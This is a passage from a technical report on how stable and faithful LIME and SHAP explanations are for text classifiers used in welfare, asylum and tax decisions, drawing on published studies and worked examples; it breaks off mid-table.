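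Two words are most likely to swap ranks between runs when their coefficients are close. Suppose the coefficients of two words average 0.10 and 0.08 over many runs, each with a standard deviation of 0.02. If the errors are independent, the weaker word ranks higher in about 24% of runs. Using ten times as many perturbed documents would cut the standard deviation to about 0.006 and the share of runs with the order reversed to about 1%. According to *Green LIME*, even the sign of a variable's effect can differ between runs.

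A random seed, a number that fixes the sequence of random draws, makes LIME repeat a run exactly. With the seed on file, the tribunal could reproduce the March list. The list would still depend on an arbitrary seed, and another might put "children" in place of "Friday". An office should therefore compare results from several seeds before relying on any one. SHAP's default method for text makes no random draws, so it should return the same result each time. Kernel SHAP does sample, but in a test on tables of data, *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) found LIME 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent than Kernel SHAP across repeated runs.

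### How many perturbed documents researchers use

The theoretical bound on LIME's sample size is far too large to be useful, so researchers have found workable numbers by trial and error. In *Why I'm not Answering*, Dhaubhadel, Mohd-Yusof and colleagues (2020) used LIME on a neural network that classifies cancer pathology reports for US registries. The network took in up to 1,500 tokens of each report. LIME's output was stable enough to draw conclusions from only when they used 100,000 perturbed documents per report, 20 times the default.

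In a later study of reports up to 3,000 tokens long, *Global explainability of a deep abstaining classifier*, the same group (Dhaubhadel, Mohd-Yusof and colleagues, 2025) found that LIME's default of 5,000 samples gave explanations that changed from run to run. After rerunning LIME on hundreds of reports, they put the minimum at about 50,000 samples. Explaining 1,000 reports then took roughly 80 hours, so an office that flagged 500 such documents a day would need about 40 hours of computing for each day's flags. The researchers switched to a gradient-based method that took 50 minutes per 1,000 reports, but an office can't use that method without access to its classifier's internals.

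Short texts need far fewer perturbed documents. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, explained a classifier of news texts averaging about 44 words, and found that attributions stopped changing noticeably at 500 perturbed documents. Length is not the only factor, since the longer pathology reports needed fewer than the shorter ones. The classifiers differed, and the researchers may also have defined "stable" differently.

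An office can copy a procedure from these studies for choosing the number of perturbed versions, but not the number itself. In *Computational identification of regulatory statements in EU legislation*, Brandsma, Blom-Hansen and colleagues (2025) explained a classifier that picks out sentences imposing a rule on someone. They raised the number of perturbed versions of each sentence until the attributions were stable over several runs. This took so much computation that they explained only 300 of their roughly 1,450 test sentences. An office could test its longest letters this way, doubling the number until the marked words stop changing between runs.

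### Settings and retraining

More computing does not remove the effect of settings such as LIME's bandwidth, and the form in which data reaches the classifier also affects the explanation. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* grouped one continuous variable into bands, as if replacing an exact income with an income bracket, without changing the classifier. The predicted class changed in at most 5.8% of cases, but 45% to 94% of cases had a large change in SHAP values without a change of class. The ranking of the variables hardly changed. A display that shades words by the size of their attributions could therefore look quite different after such a change, while a ranked list would look almost the same.

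Retraining is harder to guard against, because it gives the tribunal a different classifier to explain. Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, trained 200 copies of a transformer on the same data, changing only the random seed. They kept only the copies with equivalent accuracy and only the texts that all those copies labelled alike. Their explanation method involves no random sampling, so any difference in the explanations came from training.

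When the classifier only had to distinguish sentences containing "John" from sentences containing "James", the explanations were almost identical across copies. The researchers then replaced "James" with random words, so that only the absence of "John" defined the other class. Each copy's explanation for that class correlated at only about 0.7 with the average of the others. This matters for a claimant whose urgent message went unflagged, because "not urgent" often means that the classifier found no alarming phrase, which leaves the explanation no obvious word to mark. Explanations also varied more for a classifier that separated news from opinion than for one that separated astrophysics from mathematics, probably because the two sciences have more distinct vocabularies. Sorting letters by vulnerability seems closer to the harder task of separating news from opinion.

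### When LIME and SHAP disagree

Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom said they had often encountered disagreement between explanation methods. All but one thought that the numbers from different methods were not directly comparable. The researchers therefore measured disagreement by comparing the top words, their order and their signs, as the data scientists did.

Take the message "I still have nowhere to sleep and can't cope", with these invented lists of its four strongest words:

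| Rank | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "sleep" (+) | "nowhere" (+) |
| 2 | "nowhere" (+) | "sleep" (+) |
| 3 | "still" (−) | "still" (+) |
| 4 | "cope" (+) | "to" (+) |

Feature agreement is the number of words that appear on both lists divided by the length of one list, here 3/4. Sign agreement also requires the same sign, which leaves "sleep" and "nowhere", or 2/4. Rank agreement requires the same position, which leaves only "still", or 1/4. Signed rank agreement requires the same sign and the same position, and no word meets both conditions, so it is 0/4.

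Two further measures compare how the two methods rank a chosen set of words, such as those a reviewer cares about. For "sleep", "nowhere" and "still", Spearman's rank correlation is 0.5. Pairwise rank agreement, the share of word pairs that both methods put in the same order, is 2/3.

On the news texts, Krishna and colleagues compared the top 11 words from LIME, Kernel SHAP and four gradient-based methods. Rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. This measure counts only words that hold the same position in both lists, so one extra word at the top of a list can reduce it to zero. Rank correlation over all words was higher, at 0.4 to 0.6 between LIME and the other methods and 0.2 to 0.4 for Kernel SHAP. Feature agreement, the share of top words that two lists have in common, would be 0.25 by chance for a 44-word text, so a figure of 0.5 would be only twice what chance would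 give. LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed much better on images divided into regions, sharing 95% of the top regions. Krishna and colleagues suspect that disagreement grows with the number of features, in which case the methods would disagree more on long letters.

They also asked 25 researchers and practitioners which of two conflicting explanations they would rely on. The explanations were of predictions about criminal defendants, made from seven variables in a table rather than from text. Participants chose Kernel SHAP in 66.7% of the disagreements that involved it. About a third of their reasons concerned the method's theory or publication date, and another third appealed to intuition, which favours the plausible explanation over the faithful one. The 14 participants who had met such conflicts at work had more to go on than a caseworker would, yet seven used personal rules of thumb, five had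 no way to resolve the conflicts, and only two proposed measuring something like fidelity.

*PLEX* (2025) found similar gaps when it compared LIME with a new method that needs no perturbed documents, using sentences labelled by emotion. The two methods chose the same top word nearly 80% of the time, but shared only about half of their top three words. The overlap rose again for longer lists, which is unsurprising because the sentences were short and offered few other words to choose from.

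In a credit-risk model, *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) found that LIME and SHAP shared eight of their ten most important variables over the whole dataset. However, home ownership ranked first under LIME and eleventh under SHAP. A letter naming the top four factors, as the Swedish employment service's letters do, would mention home ownership only if the ranking came from LIME. The paper also warns that averaging two such rankings produces a third that is "not the consensus of anything".

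The study closest to DWP's scanner is *A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification*, by Díaz Esteban-Herreros, Muñoz-Valero and colleagues (2026). Their classifier, like the scanner, judges whether a statement about a category follows from the text. They compared the top 20 words from LIME, SHAP and three other methods using the Jaccard index, which is the number of shared words divided by the number of distinct words across both lists. Two such lists that share 12 words score 12/28, or 0.43. The methods agreed closely in well-defined medical categories but much less in ambiguous ones, where the classifier also performed worse. Ambiguous cases are probably more common in appeals than in the routine post, so reviewers should expect the methods to disagree more on appeals.

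LIME and SHAP sometimes disagree even when neither method is faulty. Sarpong and Commey advise first checking that both methods explain the same output, split the text into the same units, treat absent words the same way and have run long enough. At their default settings, LIME and SHAP fail this check because LIME deletes whole words while SHAP masks tokens.

### Agreement does not prove correctness

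If disagreement is a warning, agreement might seem to be reassuring. But an unsuitable way of removing words can mislead LIME and SHAP at once. The message "I do not feel safe", where a mask changed one of the scores, gives these attributions when both methods remove words in the same way, with LIME at its default bandwidth:

| How words disappear | Method | "not" | "safe" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | LIME | 0.52 | 0.37 |
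| Deletion | SHAP | 0.425 | 0.275 |
| Mask | LIME | 0.36 | 0.46 |
| Mask | SHAP | 0.30 | 0.40 |

Both methods rank "not" first when words are deleted and "safe" first when they are masked. A reviewer who saw only one half of the table would see the two methods agree completely on the order, but would not know that the order depends on how the software represents a missing word. Agreement would be better evidence if it held across deletion, masks and fluent replacements.

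Agreement can also result from training. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) treats the amount of disagreement between explanation methods as something developers can control when they train a model. When a supplier reports that LIME and SHAP agree on its classifier, reviewers may therefore learn more about the training than about either explanation. More generally, as Sarpong and Commey note, whoever builds a classifier can make its explanations misleading, so a reviewer depends on the builder's good faith or on independent testing.

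### What to record on file

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that report attributions, including the model, the baseline, the number of samples and the random seeds. A file note for a single decision needs much of the same information, together with the document itself:

| Record | Reason |
|---|---|
| The exact text the classifier received | Scanning errors alter words |
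| The classifier's version and the date of the run | Retraining can change the explanation but not the label |
| The label, score and threshold, and whether the attributions are in probabilities or log-odds | The unit can change which words rank highest |
| The explanation method, software package and version | Defaults may change with an update |
| How the software split the text and removed words | Both affect the attributions |
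| LIME's bandwidth and word limit, or SHAP's mask and grouping | These can change a word's sign or rank |
| The number of classifier runs and the random seed | Together they fix the random draws |
| Every attribution, with its range over several seeds | A later reader can see which differences are due to chance |
| For LIME, the surrogate's R² and its prediction for the document | A poor fit makes the marked words less reliable |

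Most of the information in the note is the same for every case, so software can fill it in automatically. The classifier is harder to keep. If a supplier replaces the model and deletes the old version, nobody can rerun the explanation, even with a complete note. A public body should therefore require its supplier to keep each version in working order until the time for appeals has passed.

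## Whether explanations expose a classifier that relies on the wrong words

The best argument for LIME and SHAP is that they can reveal when a classifier relies on a spurious cue, a word or pattern that predicts the label in the training data but has no proper bearing on the decision. A classifier can do well in testing because it has learned such a cue. If an explanation marks the cue, a person who knows the subject can see that something is wrong, even if the attribution is inexact, say a third too large.

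### The newsgroup classifier

The original example for LIME uses 20 Newsgroups, a collection of online discussion posts long used to test text classifiers. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a support vector machine, a standard type of classifier at the time, to separate posts about atheism from posts about Christianity. It labelled 94% of new posts correctly. When LIME was used to explain the label of one post, it marked "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have no connection with atheism or Christianity.

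"Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. If the two classes were the same size, a rule based only on this word would be right about 72% of the time. The test posts came from the same newsgroups and had similar headers, so the 94% accuracy did not reveal the problem. Test data often contain the same spurious cues as the training data, according to *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), and average accuracy then overstates how well a classifier will do elsewhere. Removing the headers did not solve the problem, because the classifier then relied on the names of frequent posters.

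Reading the posts doesn't reveal the flaw either. Ribeiro and colleagues cite an earlier study whose participants looked at many mistakes on this dataset without noticing the flaw. They add that many researchers had unwittingly published classifiers with the same flaw.

### Non-experts choose and repair a classifier

Ribeiro and colleagues then tested whether people without machine-learning expertise could use such explanations. They made a second classifier by removing many of the misleading words by hand. To estimate how well both would work outside the newsgroups, they collected 819 web pages about atheism and 819 about Christianity.

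| | Accuracy on new newsgroup posts | Accuracy on web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned classifier | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Anyone who chose by test accuracy would pick the worse classifier. Each version of the experiment had 100 participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, all with a basic knowledge of religion. Each participant saw up to six posts, with up to six marked words from each classifier side by side, and said which classifier would do better in the real world. Participants were good at finding the better classifier in every version, and did best with LIME when software chose the posts.

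To choose posts, the software first explains all of them. It then gives each word an importance equal to the square root of the sum of its absolute weights across the explanations. A word with a weight of 0.4 in 100 posts gets about 6.3, and a word with that weight in a single post gets about 0.6. The software picks posts one at a time, taking the one whose explanation adds the most importance from words not yet shown. An office could use the same procedure to choose letters for a reviewer who has half an hour.

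In another experiment, ten people saw explanations of the original classifier and marked words to delete. Ribeiro and colleagues retrained the classifier separately for each person, showed each new version to five more people, and repeated this step, producing 250 classifiers after three rounds. A round took 3.6 minutes on average. Accuracy on the web pages rose, although the participants did not know those pages existed. Of the roughly 200 deleted words, 174 were chosen by at least half of the users.

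This is strong evidence that people can find and remove a bad cue without knowing how a classifier works. But the task made the cue easier to find. Header words are plainly irrelevant to religion, and in the first experiment people could compare the bad classifier with a cleaner one, which a caseworker would not have. The cue was also common enough that six posts picked at random have about a 77% chance of including "Posting" at least once. Deleting the wrong words also does not ensure that a classifier relies on the right ones, and even the hand-cleaned version was wrong about nearly a third of the web pages.

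### Cues planted in text

The planted-word test by Bastings and colleagues is stricter. They used three kinds of cue. One was a single invented word that set the label. Another was a word that set the label only if a certain second word was also present. The last was a pair of words whose order set the label. This table gives LIME's results for BERT, using 3,000 perturbed documents and a token for unknown words in place of each missing word:

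| Planted cue | Short film reviews | Long film reviews | Wikipedia comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| One word | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| A word that needs a second word | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.59 |
| Two words in a certain order | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.78 |

The figures are the share of planted words that LIME ranked first, or in the top two when the words were planted as a pair. LIME almost always found a word planted alone. Its score of 0.59 for pairs is poor, because finding only one of the two words in every document would give 0.5. A reviewer who sees only half of a cue may not recognise it. Film-review classifiers, for example, learn to rely on ratings such as "3 out of 10", and a mark on "3" alone would mean little.

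LIME's scores also depended on its settings. With only 100 perturbed documents, its score for a single word in the Wikipedia comments fell from 1.00 to 0.67. Deleting words, LIME's default, did worse on average than replacing them. A simple gradient-based method did better than LIME on BERT, scoring at least 0.87 in every test. On an older type of network, however, it found only about half of the planted words in six of nine tests. Bastings and colleagues did not test SHAP.

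A much rarer cue can still mislead a classifier. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, planted actors' names in film reviews and trained GPT-2, an early language model, to tell positive reviews from negative ones. The names were in only 0.3% of the 24,862 training reviews, or about 75. The model labelled 84% of positive reviews correctly with their original names, but only 54% after the researchers inserted an actor whose name had appeared only in negative training reviews. When the names were in 1% of the training reviews, the model mislabelled all the positive reviews altered in this way.

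LIME gave the planted names clearly different scores from random names, and separated the two better than Integrated Gradients did. But Eshuijs and colleagues knew which names to compare. In an office's mail, the classifier might rely on the name of a landlord or an advice centre. If that name appears in 0.3% of letters, a reviewer who reads the explanations of 100 random letters has only a 26% chance of seeing it at least once. The overall error rate would hardly reveal the problem, since getting all of those letters wrong adds at most 0.3 percentage points.

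### Cues that nobody suspects

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied the case where a reviewer doesn't know what to look for. They used images and did not test LIME or SHAP, so their results apply to letters only by analogy. In one experiment, they pasted a hospital's tag onto hand X-rays of children before puberty, and a neural network learned to predict the age group from the tag.

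Gradient-based attributions highlighted the tag when an X-ray had one. An engineer who checks only X-rays without the tag may never learn of the problem, because there is no tag to highlight. The methods also highlighted the tag for networks that didn't use it. An office that sees a suspicious word highlighted therefore has reason to test the classifier, but not yet proof of a fault.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a classifier of dog breeds, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). People who hadn't been warned about spurious cues gave the faulty classifier a median of 4 without explanations and 3 with attributions. The attributions made them less confident, but not enough to reject it. Among people who saw attributions, a warning didn't lower the median further. The median fell to 2 only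 among people who were warned and saw a different kind of explanation, which measures reliance on a concept named in advance.

Ribeiro and colleagues had a better result with images. They deliberately trained a classifier to recognise wolves by the snow behind them and showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. Before seeing explanations, 12 students mentioned snow as a possible cue and 10 trusted the classifier. Afterwards, 25 mentioned snow and 3 trusted it. However, snow is easy to name once an explanation highlights it, and nearly half of the students had already thought of it. The study also had no comparison group that looked at the pictures a second time without explanations.

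Researchers still dispute whether explanations can reveal unknown cues. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another measure and argues that some explanation methods may detect them. Meanwhile, Adebayo and colleagues give sound practical advice that a person who suspects a cue should explain documents that contain it, for the label it is thought to favour. For example, a reviewer who suspects that an advice centre's letterhead makes letters look routine should explain the "routine" scores of letters with that letterhead.

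### Flags that depended on key words

The words an explanation marks can make some faults in administrative records harder to notice. DWP trained its journal-message classifier on 53,635 messages that staff had flagged as urgent and a random sample of 5,354,268 others. Because staff had flagged only messages with certain key words, DWP acknowledges that urgent messages without them may be labelled non-urgent in the data.

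Nobody knows how many urgent messages were labelled non-urgent. If one in 1,000 of the messages labelled non-urgent was in fact urgent, the data would contain about 5,400 hidden urgent messages, a tenth of the number labelled urgent. Training on these labels does not teach the classifier to raise the score of an urgent message that lacks the key words, and it leads the classifier to count phrases typical of such messages as evidence that a message is not urgent.

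Suppose "eviction" was one of the key words. When a claimant writes it, the classifier flags the message and LIME or SHAP marks the word. The mark is faithful, since removing "eviction" would clear the flag, and plausible, since eviction is urgent. A caseworker who reviewed a thousand such explanations would find nothing wrong. Another claimant writes "I won't be a problem for anyone after Friday". The classifier doesn't flag this message, so it gets no explanation. If somebody asked for one, the attributions would be close to zero, just as they would be for a harmless message.

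*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) shows the same problem with images. Its classifier learned to recognise sheep by an artificial patch in the training pictures and often mistook sheep without the patch for cows. An explanation of such a mistake cannot highlight a patch that isn't in the picture, so finding the cause requires looking at the training data.

The tool's reported recall may therefore be too high. If 70% of urgent messages contained a key word, and the tool flagged 79.7% of those but only 20% of the rest, it would catch about 62% of all urgent messages. A test that used the old labels would still report 79.7%.

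DWP's text cleaning adds a smaller risk. It removes emojis, stop words (very common words such as "the"), and very rare words, which could include a misspelling of "eviction". Many standard stop-word lists include "not". DWP doesn't publish its list, but if "not" is on it and no phrase search preserves it, the classifier receives the same input from "I do not feel safe" and "I do feel safe". A reviewer might notice that LIME gives "not" no weight, but only by checking the words that LIME leaves unmarked.

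The remedy is to read unflagged messages, as case managers already do. DWP can use the flags they add for retraining, and an analyst could use them to list the phrases that the classifier lacks. Checking a random sample would take far more reading. If the tool missed 2,030 urgent messages among about 1.95 million unflagged ones, as in the invented month used earlier, reading 10,000 of them would turn up about ten. The purpose of the check would be to find out whether the true number is higher, as it would be if many urgent messages lack the key words.

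### Case notes are the caseworker's words

Claimants choose the words in their journal messages, but caseworkers choose the words in case files. *Rethinking "Risk" in Algorithmic Systems Through A Computational Narrative Analysis of Casenotes* (Saxena, Moon and colleagues, 2023) studies notes from a child-welfare agency in the American Midwest and warns against using them to predict risk. Some caseworkers described how a child behaved on the way to a visit, while others recorded only the essentials. Inexperienced staff may leave out their own mistakes. In one case, a caseworker avoided holding joint visits for their own comfort, and the researchers learned of it only because a colleague had written it down. A risk in the notes may also be a passing event, such as bullying at school, that caseworkers recorded because it was noteworthy that day.

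*Beyond Predictive Algorithms in Child Welfare* (Moon, Saxena and colleagues, 2024) also found that caseworkers left out details for legal reasons when a criminal investigation was under way. It cites police reports on one case in which one officer described a home as being in fair condition with food, and another described it as dirty with no food. The researchers trained classifiers on notes about 277 families to predict whether children would return to their parents. The best classifier that used only the notes recognised 36% of the cases in which children did not return, while a coin toss would have caught half. It worked from a summary of each family's notes as 19 topics, so a modern language model might well do better with the full text, but it could not recover information missing from the notes.

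In those notes, caseworkers repeatedly record that they tried to reach a parent and left a voicemail. A classifier could learn a misleading association from these entries. In an invented example, caseworker A records every call and handles difficult cases, while caseworker B rarely records calls and handles easier ones.

| | Notes with "voicemail" | Children not returned | Notes without it | Children not returned |
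|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworker A | 80 | 32 (40%) | 20 | 8 (40%) |
| Caseworker B | 10 | 1 (10%) | 90 | 9 (10%) |
| Both | 90 | 33 (37%) | 110 | 17 (15%) |

Within each caseworker's files, the word "voicemail" makes no difference to the outcome. In the combined data, it seems to more than double the risk, so a classifier that isn't given the author of the notes will probably use it. LIME or SHAP would then mark "voicemail" in a family's file, and a reviewer could easily take this as evidence that the parent avoids contact. But the parent may work night shifts, or may have caseworker A. The reviewer can't tell from a single file and would have to compare files by author to find out.

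### Searching across many documents

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates this kind of comparison. A language model reads training texts without their labels and proposes patterns, each a short test that a computer can run, such as whether a text contains "never". Software counts how often each pattern occurs with each label and keeps the associations that also appear in a separate part of the data. A language model then rewrites texts to remove each remaining pattern without changing the texts' meaning, and the software measures how much the classifier's score changes.

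The rewriting step matters because a classifier doesn't use every association in its training data. Ravuru and Srivastava tested ten patterns in MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs labelled by whether one sentence follows from the other. BERT relied on nine of them and RoBERTa on six. One pattern multiplied the odds of its label by ten, but neither classifier relied on it. An office that only counted words would have wrongly concluded that both did.

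DWP's whitemail scanner uses a model trained on this collection. Ravuru and Srivastava confirmed, among other cues, that a classifier is more likely to decide that a statement follows from a text if the two share words. They did not test DWP's model, but if it has the same weakness, a letter that says "we are no longer in financial hardship" could match the theme "financial hardship" better than one that describes an empty fridge. LIME might mark "financial hardship" in the first letter, which would look sensible, so the fault would show only if somebody compared letters or reworded them.

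UNMASK misses cues that no simple test can express, such as topic or writing style, and a rewrite may change more than the pattern it is meant to remove. It also requires training data that a public body may not have. An office could still run a simpler version on its own mail. It would list the words that LIME or SHAP marks most often across several hundred letters, ask caseworkers which ones look odd, and reword letters to test those words.

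### One case, many cases or none

The faults differ mainly in how many documents a reviewer needs to see:

| Fault | What could reveal it |
|---|---|
| The classifier uses a word that could never matter, such as "Posting" | One explanation, if the document contains the word |
| It uses a sensible-looking word that reflects recording habits, such as "voicemail" | Comparing many files by author |
| It uses a rare name | A search for documents with that name |
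| It uses a pattern such as overlap or length | Rewording many documents and scoring them again |
| Staff never labelled some urgent messages as urgent | Reading unflagged messages, not explanations |
| A caseworker left something out of the notes | Other records, or the family's own account |

Sensitive words are a special case because somebody may have a motive to hide a classifier's reliance on them. *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (2025) cites studies in which LIME and SHAP revealed that biased classifiers relied on words about gender or race. It also cites work showing that developers can train a model to give such words little apparent importance while it remains biased. An explanation that doesn't highlight "she" is therefore weak evidence that a purchased classifier ignores gender. An office can get better evidence by changing "she" to "he" throughout a few hundred real letters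 and comparing the scores. This check is harder to evade than one that deletes words, because the altered letters still read like ordinary mail.

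## What legal specialists found in the marked words

Only readers who know the subject can easily spot a bad cue in a list of marked words, and most readers in the experiments so far were crowd workers or students. Few researchers have shown such explanations to lawyers. In the study closest to an administrative appeal, which comes from Denmark, three specialists in asylum law looked at explanations from LIME and two other methods, and LIME came out worst.

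### The files and the network

In Denmark, the Immigration Service makes the first decision on asylum claims, and every rejection goes automatically to the Refugee Appeals Board. Muddamsetty, Jahromi and colleagues trained a classifier to predict the board's decisions from about 15,500 of its case files, dated 1995 to January 2021 (*Danish Asylum Adjudication using Deep Neural Networks and Natural Language Processing*, 2023). A file gives the applicant's country, religion and other personal details, the reasons for seeking asylum, and the steps in the case so far. Many also include an application form or an interview transcript.

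Each file ends with the board's reasoning, which would have revealed the outcome, so a program removed the text under the heading "Flygtningenævnet udtaler" ("the Refugee Appeals Board states"). That left 14,987 usable files, of which 12,543 ended in rejection and 2,373 in a grant of asylum. The board had sent the other 71 cases back, and the researchers dropped them from the final model.

The classifier is a convolutional network, an older and simpler type of neural network than a transformer. It applies 128 small pattern detectors to every run of four consecutive words, then averages each detector's response over the whole file. Muddamsetty and colleagues kept stop words, which developers often remove before training, because these words can carry context.

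The network was poor at recognising successful claims. The best version, trained with a heavier penalty for mistakes on the rarer grants, found only 31% of the grants in the test files, and 59% of the grants it predicted were real. Its overall accuracy was about 85%, but rejecting every claim would have achieved 84%. (A chart in the same paper shows 1,156 correct predictions out of 1,492, or 77%, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.) Since the network missed about two-thirds of the grants, there is no reason to expect a faithful explanation of its predictions to look like good legal reasoning.

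### Three specialists and three files

Jahromi, Muddamsetty and colleagues (2024) then explained an asylum network with the same scores in *SIDU-TXT*. They compared LIME with two methods that need access to the network's internals. Grad-CAM traces the gradient of the output back to the last convolutional layer and marks the words whose signals there did most to raise the score. SIDU-TXT, their own method, turns activation patterns from that layer into masks. It gives a mask more weight if the words left visible keep the score close to the original, and if the mask's result differs from those of the other masks.

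The specialists were researchers with practical experience of asylum law. Each method produced heatmaps of three files averaging 5,000 words, with words shaded by importance. The specialists judged how well each heatmap explained the prediction and whether it highlighted legally relevant words and sentences.

| Method | Relevant matter it marked | Faults |
|---|---|---|
| SIDU-TXT | Details of the claim, travel routes, motives, citizenship, religion, ethnicity | Sometimes missed critical details, such as documentation of what the applicant had been through |
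| Grad-CAM | Detailed facts and evidence, including medical assessments and the order of events | Many stop words and irrelevant passages |
| LIME | Some points about credibility | Mostly stop words, with no context |

Jahromi and colleagues conclude that the specialists had some trust in both SIDU-TXT and Grad-CAM, but that neither method is good enough for this kind of work.

The three specialists saw the heatmaps in random order and did not know which method had produced each one, which is better practice than in many such studies. But three files are very few, and the paper summarizes the specialists' views without giving ratings or results for each file. It doesn't report whether the network had predicted the three outcomes correctly, or make clear whether the specialists were independent of the paper's authors, three of whom belong to a law faculty in Copenhagen.

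The researchers were also testing their own method, SIDU-TXT, which they had tuned. They chose one of its settings by trial to make the heatmaps easier to interpret, and kept only the ten masks with the highest weights. They report no settings for LIME, so they may have used its defaults.

The LIME heatmap uses one colour for words that raise the score and another for words that lower it. The other two heatmaps use shades of a single colour, so a specialist who saw a medical assessment marked could not tell from the shading whether the network had counted it for or against the applicant.

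The specialists mainly judged whether the marked words were relevant. They did not decide the cases both with and without the heatmaps, so we can't tell from the study whether any of the three methods would have led to better or worse decisions.

### Why LIME marked stop words

One possible cause is the length of the files. A 5,000-word file might contain 1,200 distinct words. LIME has to estimate a coefficient for each of them, and its default of 5,000 perturbed documents provides only about four per coefficient. Cancer researchers needed about 50,000 perturbed documents for pathology reports that were at most 3,000 tokens long. Suppose that random sampling gives each coefficient a standard error of 0.004. Even if none of the 1,200 words had any effect, about 15 would get coefficients above 0.01 or below −0.01, so chance alone could fill LIME's default list of ten marked words. A word that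 really moved the score by 0.01 could easily be left off.

This is an inference, since nobody reran LIME on the asylum files with more perturbed documents. It also doesn't fully explain the marked words. Only about 100 of the 1,200 distinct words would be stop words, so a list drawn by chance should consist mostly of ordinary nouns and verbs.

The way LIME's results are displayed may explain the rest. LIME gives each word a single weight and marks the word everywhere it occurs. For example, its ten words might include "og" ("and"), which occurs 150 times in the file, and nine others that occur three times each. The heatmap would then have 177 marks, 85% of them on "og". A specialist reading the file would correctly say that most of the marks were on stop words, even though only one of the ten words was a stop word.

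It is also possible that LIME was right and stop words such as "og" did affect the network's output. The network averages its detectors over the whole file, so a frequent word can have a large total effect even if each occurrence has a tiny one. The 150 occurrences of "og" lie in up to 600 of the file's 4,997 four-word runs, or 12%. A word that occurs twice, such as "tortur", lies in at most eight. LIME deletes all occurrences of a word together, so removing "og" changes far more of what the network averages than removing "tortur" does. Grad-CAM, which works from the network's internals and draws no random samples, also marked many stop words.

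Stop words may even help to predict the outcome. *When Fairness Isn't Statistical* (Barale, Rovatsos and Bhuta, 2025), a study of more than 59,000 Canadian refugee decisions, found that models predicting the outcome often depended on contextual and procedural features instead of legal ones. Among the 25 judges with the most decisions, the share of negative decisions ranged from 55% to 100%. Barale and colleagues warn that such differences may have legitimate causes, for instance if judges hear different kinds of case. People also differ in how they use small words like "however" and "which". If the officials who drafted the Danish files dealt with different kinds of case, or worked in years with different grant rates, their habits of style would help a network predict the result, even if the differences in outcome had legitimate causes.

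The film reviews that Jahromi and colleagues used for their other tests give only weak evidence against LIME. For a similar network's verdicts on 100 reviews, these were the areas under the insertion and deletion curves:

| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| SIDU-TXT | 0.55 | 0.15 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.43 | 0.21 |
| LIME | 0.42 | 0.24 |

LIME ranks last in this test, but it is close to Grad-CAM, whose heatmaps for the asylum files the specialists found much more useful. The researchers did not run the test on the asylum files, where it would have helped to show whether the explanation method or the network was at fault.

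Document length can't fully explain why LIME marks uninformative words. *Contrast Is All You Need* (2023) applied LIME to classifiers that label legal provisions, which are far shorter than asylum files. For provisions about adjustments, LIME gave positive weight to informative words such as "shares" and "dividend", but also to stop words.

A fairly cheap experiment could show whether a given classifier responds to the marked stop words or the explanation is wrong. An analyst would delete those words from a few hundred files and compare the change in score with the change from deleting the same number of other words at random. If deleting the stop words changes the score at least as much, the classifier does respond to them, and the office should ask the supplier why a classifier of asylum claims depends on stop words such as "and".

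### What other lawyers preferred

Lawyers have not always rated LIME so poorly. In *Explainable artificial intelligence, lawyer's perspective*, Górski and Ramakrishna (2021) used LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM to explain a classifier of legal texts and asked legal professionals to judge the accuracy of the explanations. According to a later paper with Górski as first author, users rated LIME and SHAP about the same. The respondents could not see what the classifier had used, so their ratings must reflect how accurate the explanations seemed to a lawyer.

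The later paper, *Exploring explainable AI in the tax domain* (Górski, Kuźniacki and colleagues, 2024), concerns tax fraud in Buenos Aires. Its classifier works from a table of yes/no facts, such as whether a taxpayer's sales are out of line with labour costs, so the results don't apply directly to words in a letter. The study is still useful because it grades explanations by what a taxpayer could do with them.

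The technical members of the team used LIME, SHAP and two other methods to explain a neural network. Their colleagues with legal backgrounds generally found the raw output incomprehensible, so the team had to add a plain-language description to each explanation. Two of these legal colleagues then graded each method, from one to three plus signs, on whether a taxpayer could understand the explanation without an expert and on whether it would help the taxpayer contest the decision.

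LIME did best of the explanation methods, with two plus signs for the first question and three for the second. Its display for one taxpayer gave a 51% probability of fraud and marked the facts for and against fraud. One item marked against fraud was the authority's lack of data on a certain discrepancy in sales. A tax lawyer would know how to use both the probability and the gap in the data. Górski and colleagues still judged that LIME fell short of the minimum standard for direct use in tax decisions, because it was not quite comprehensible enough.

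The only top marks on both questions went to a Bayesian rule list, a model made of "if … then" rules that a person can read without added explanation. It was also by far the worst classifier in the study, so an authority that chose a system by the lawyers' grades alone would have chosen the least accurate one. On a test set of 195 cases, it labelled 132 of the 150 honest taxpayers as fraudulent and was right 31% of the time. The neural network was right 66% of the time, but labelling every taxpayer honest would have been right 77% of the time. The researchers say that they were not trying to build accurate models, and they deliberately did not grade how faithful the explanations were.

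### Law students' marks on Indian judgments

The largest comparison with legal readers is the one by Rawal and colleagues, who explained a transformer's predictions for 101 Indian court cases. They compared SHAP, LIME and Integrated Gradients with their own method, Rule of Thumb, which learns from the classifier's existing outputs. These are the full results, with a second measure of agreement with the annotators:

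| Method | Area under the ROC curve | Area under the precision–recall curve |
|---|---|---|
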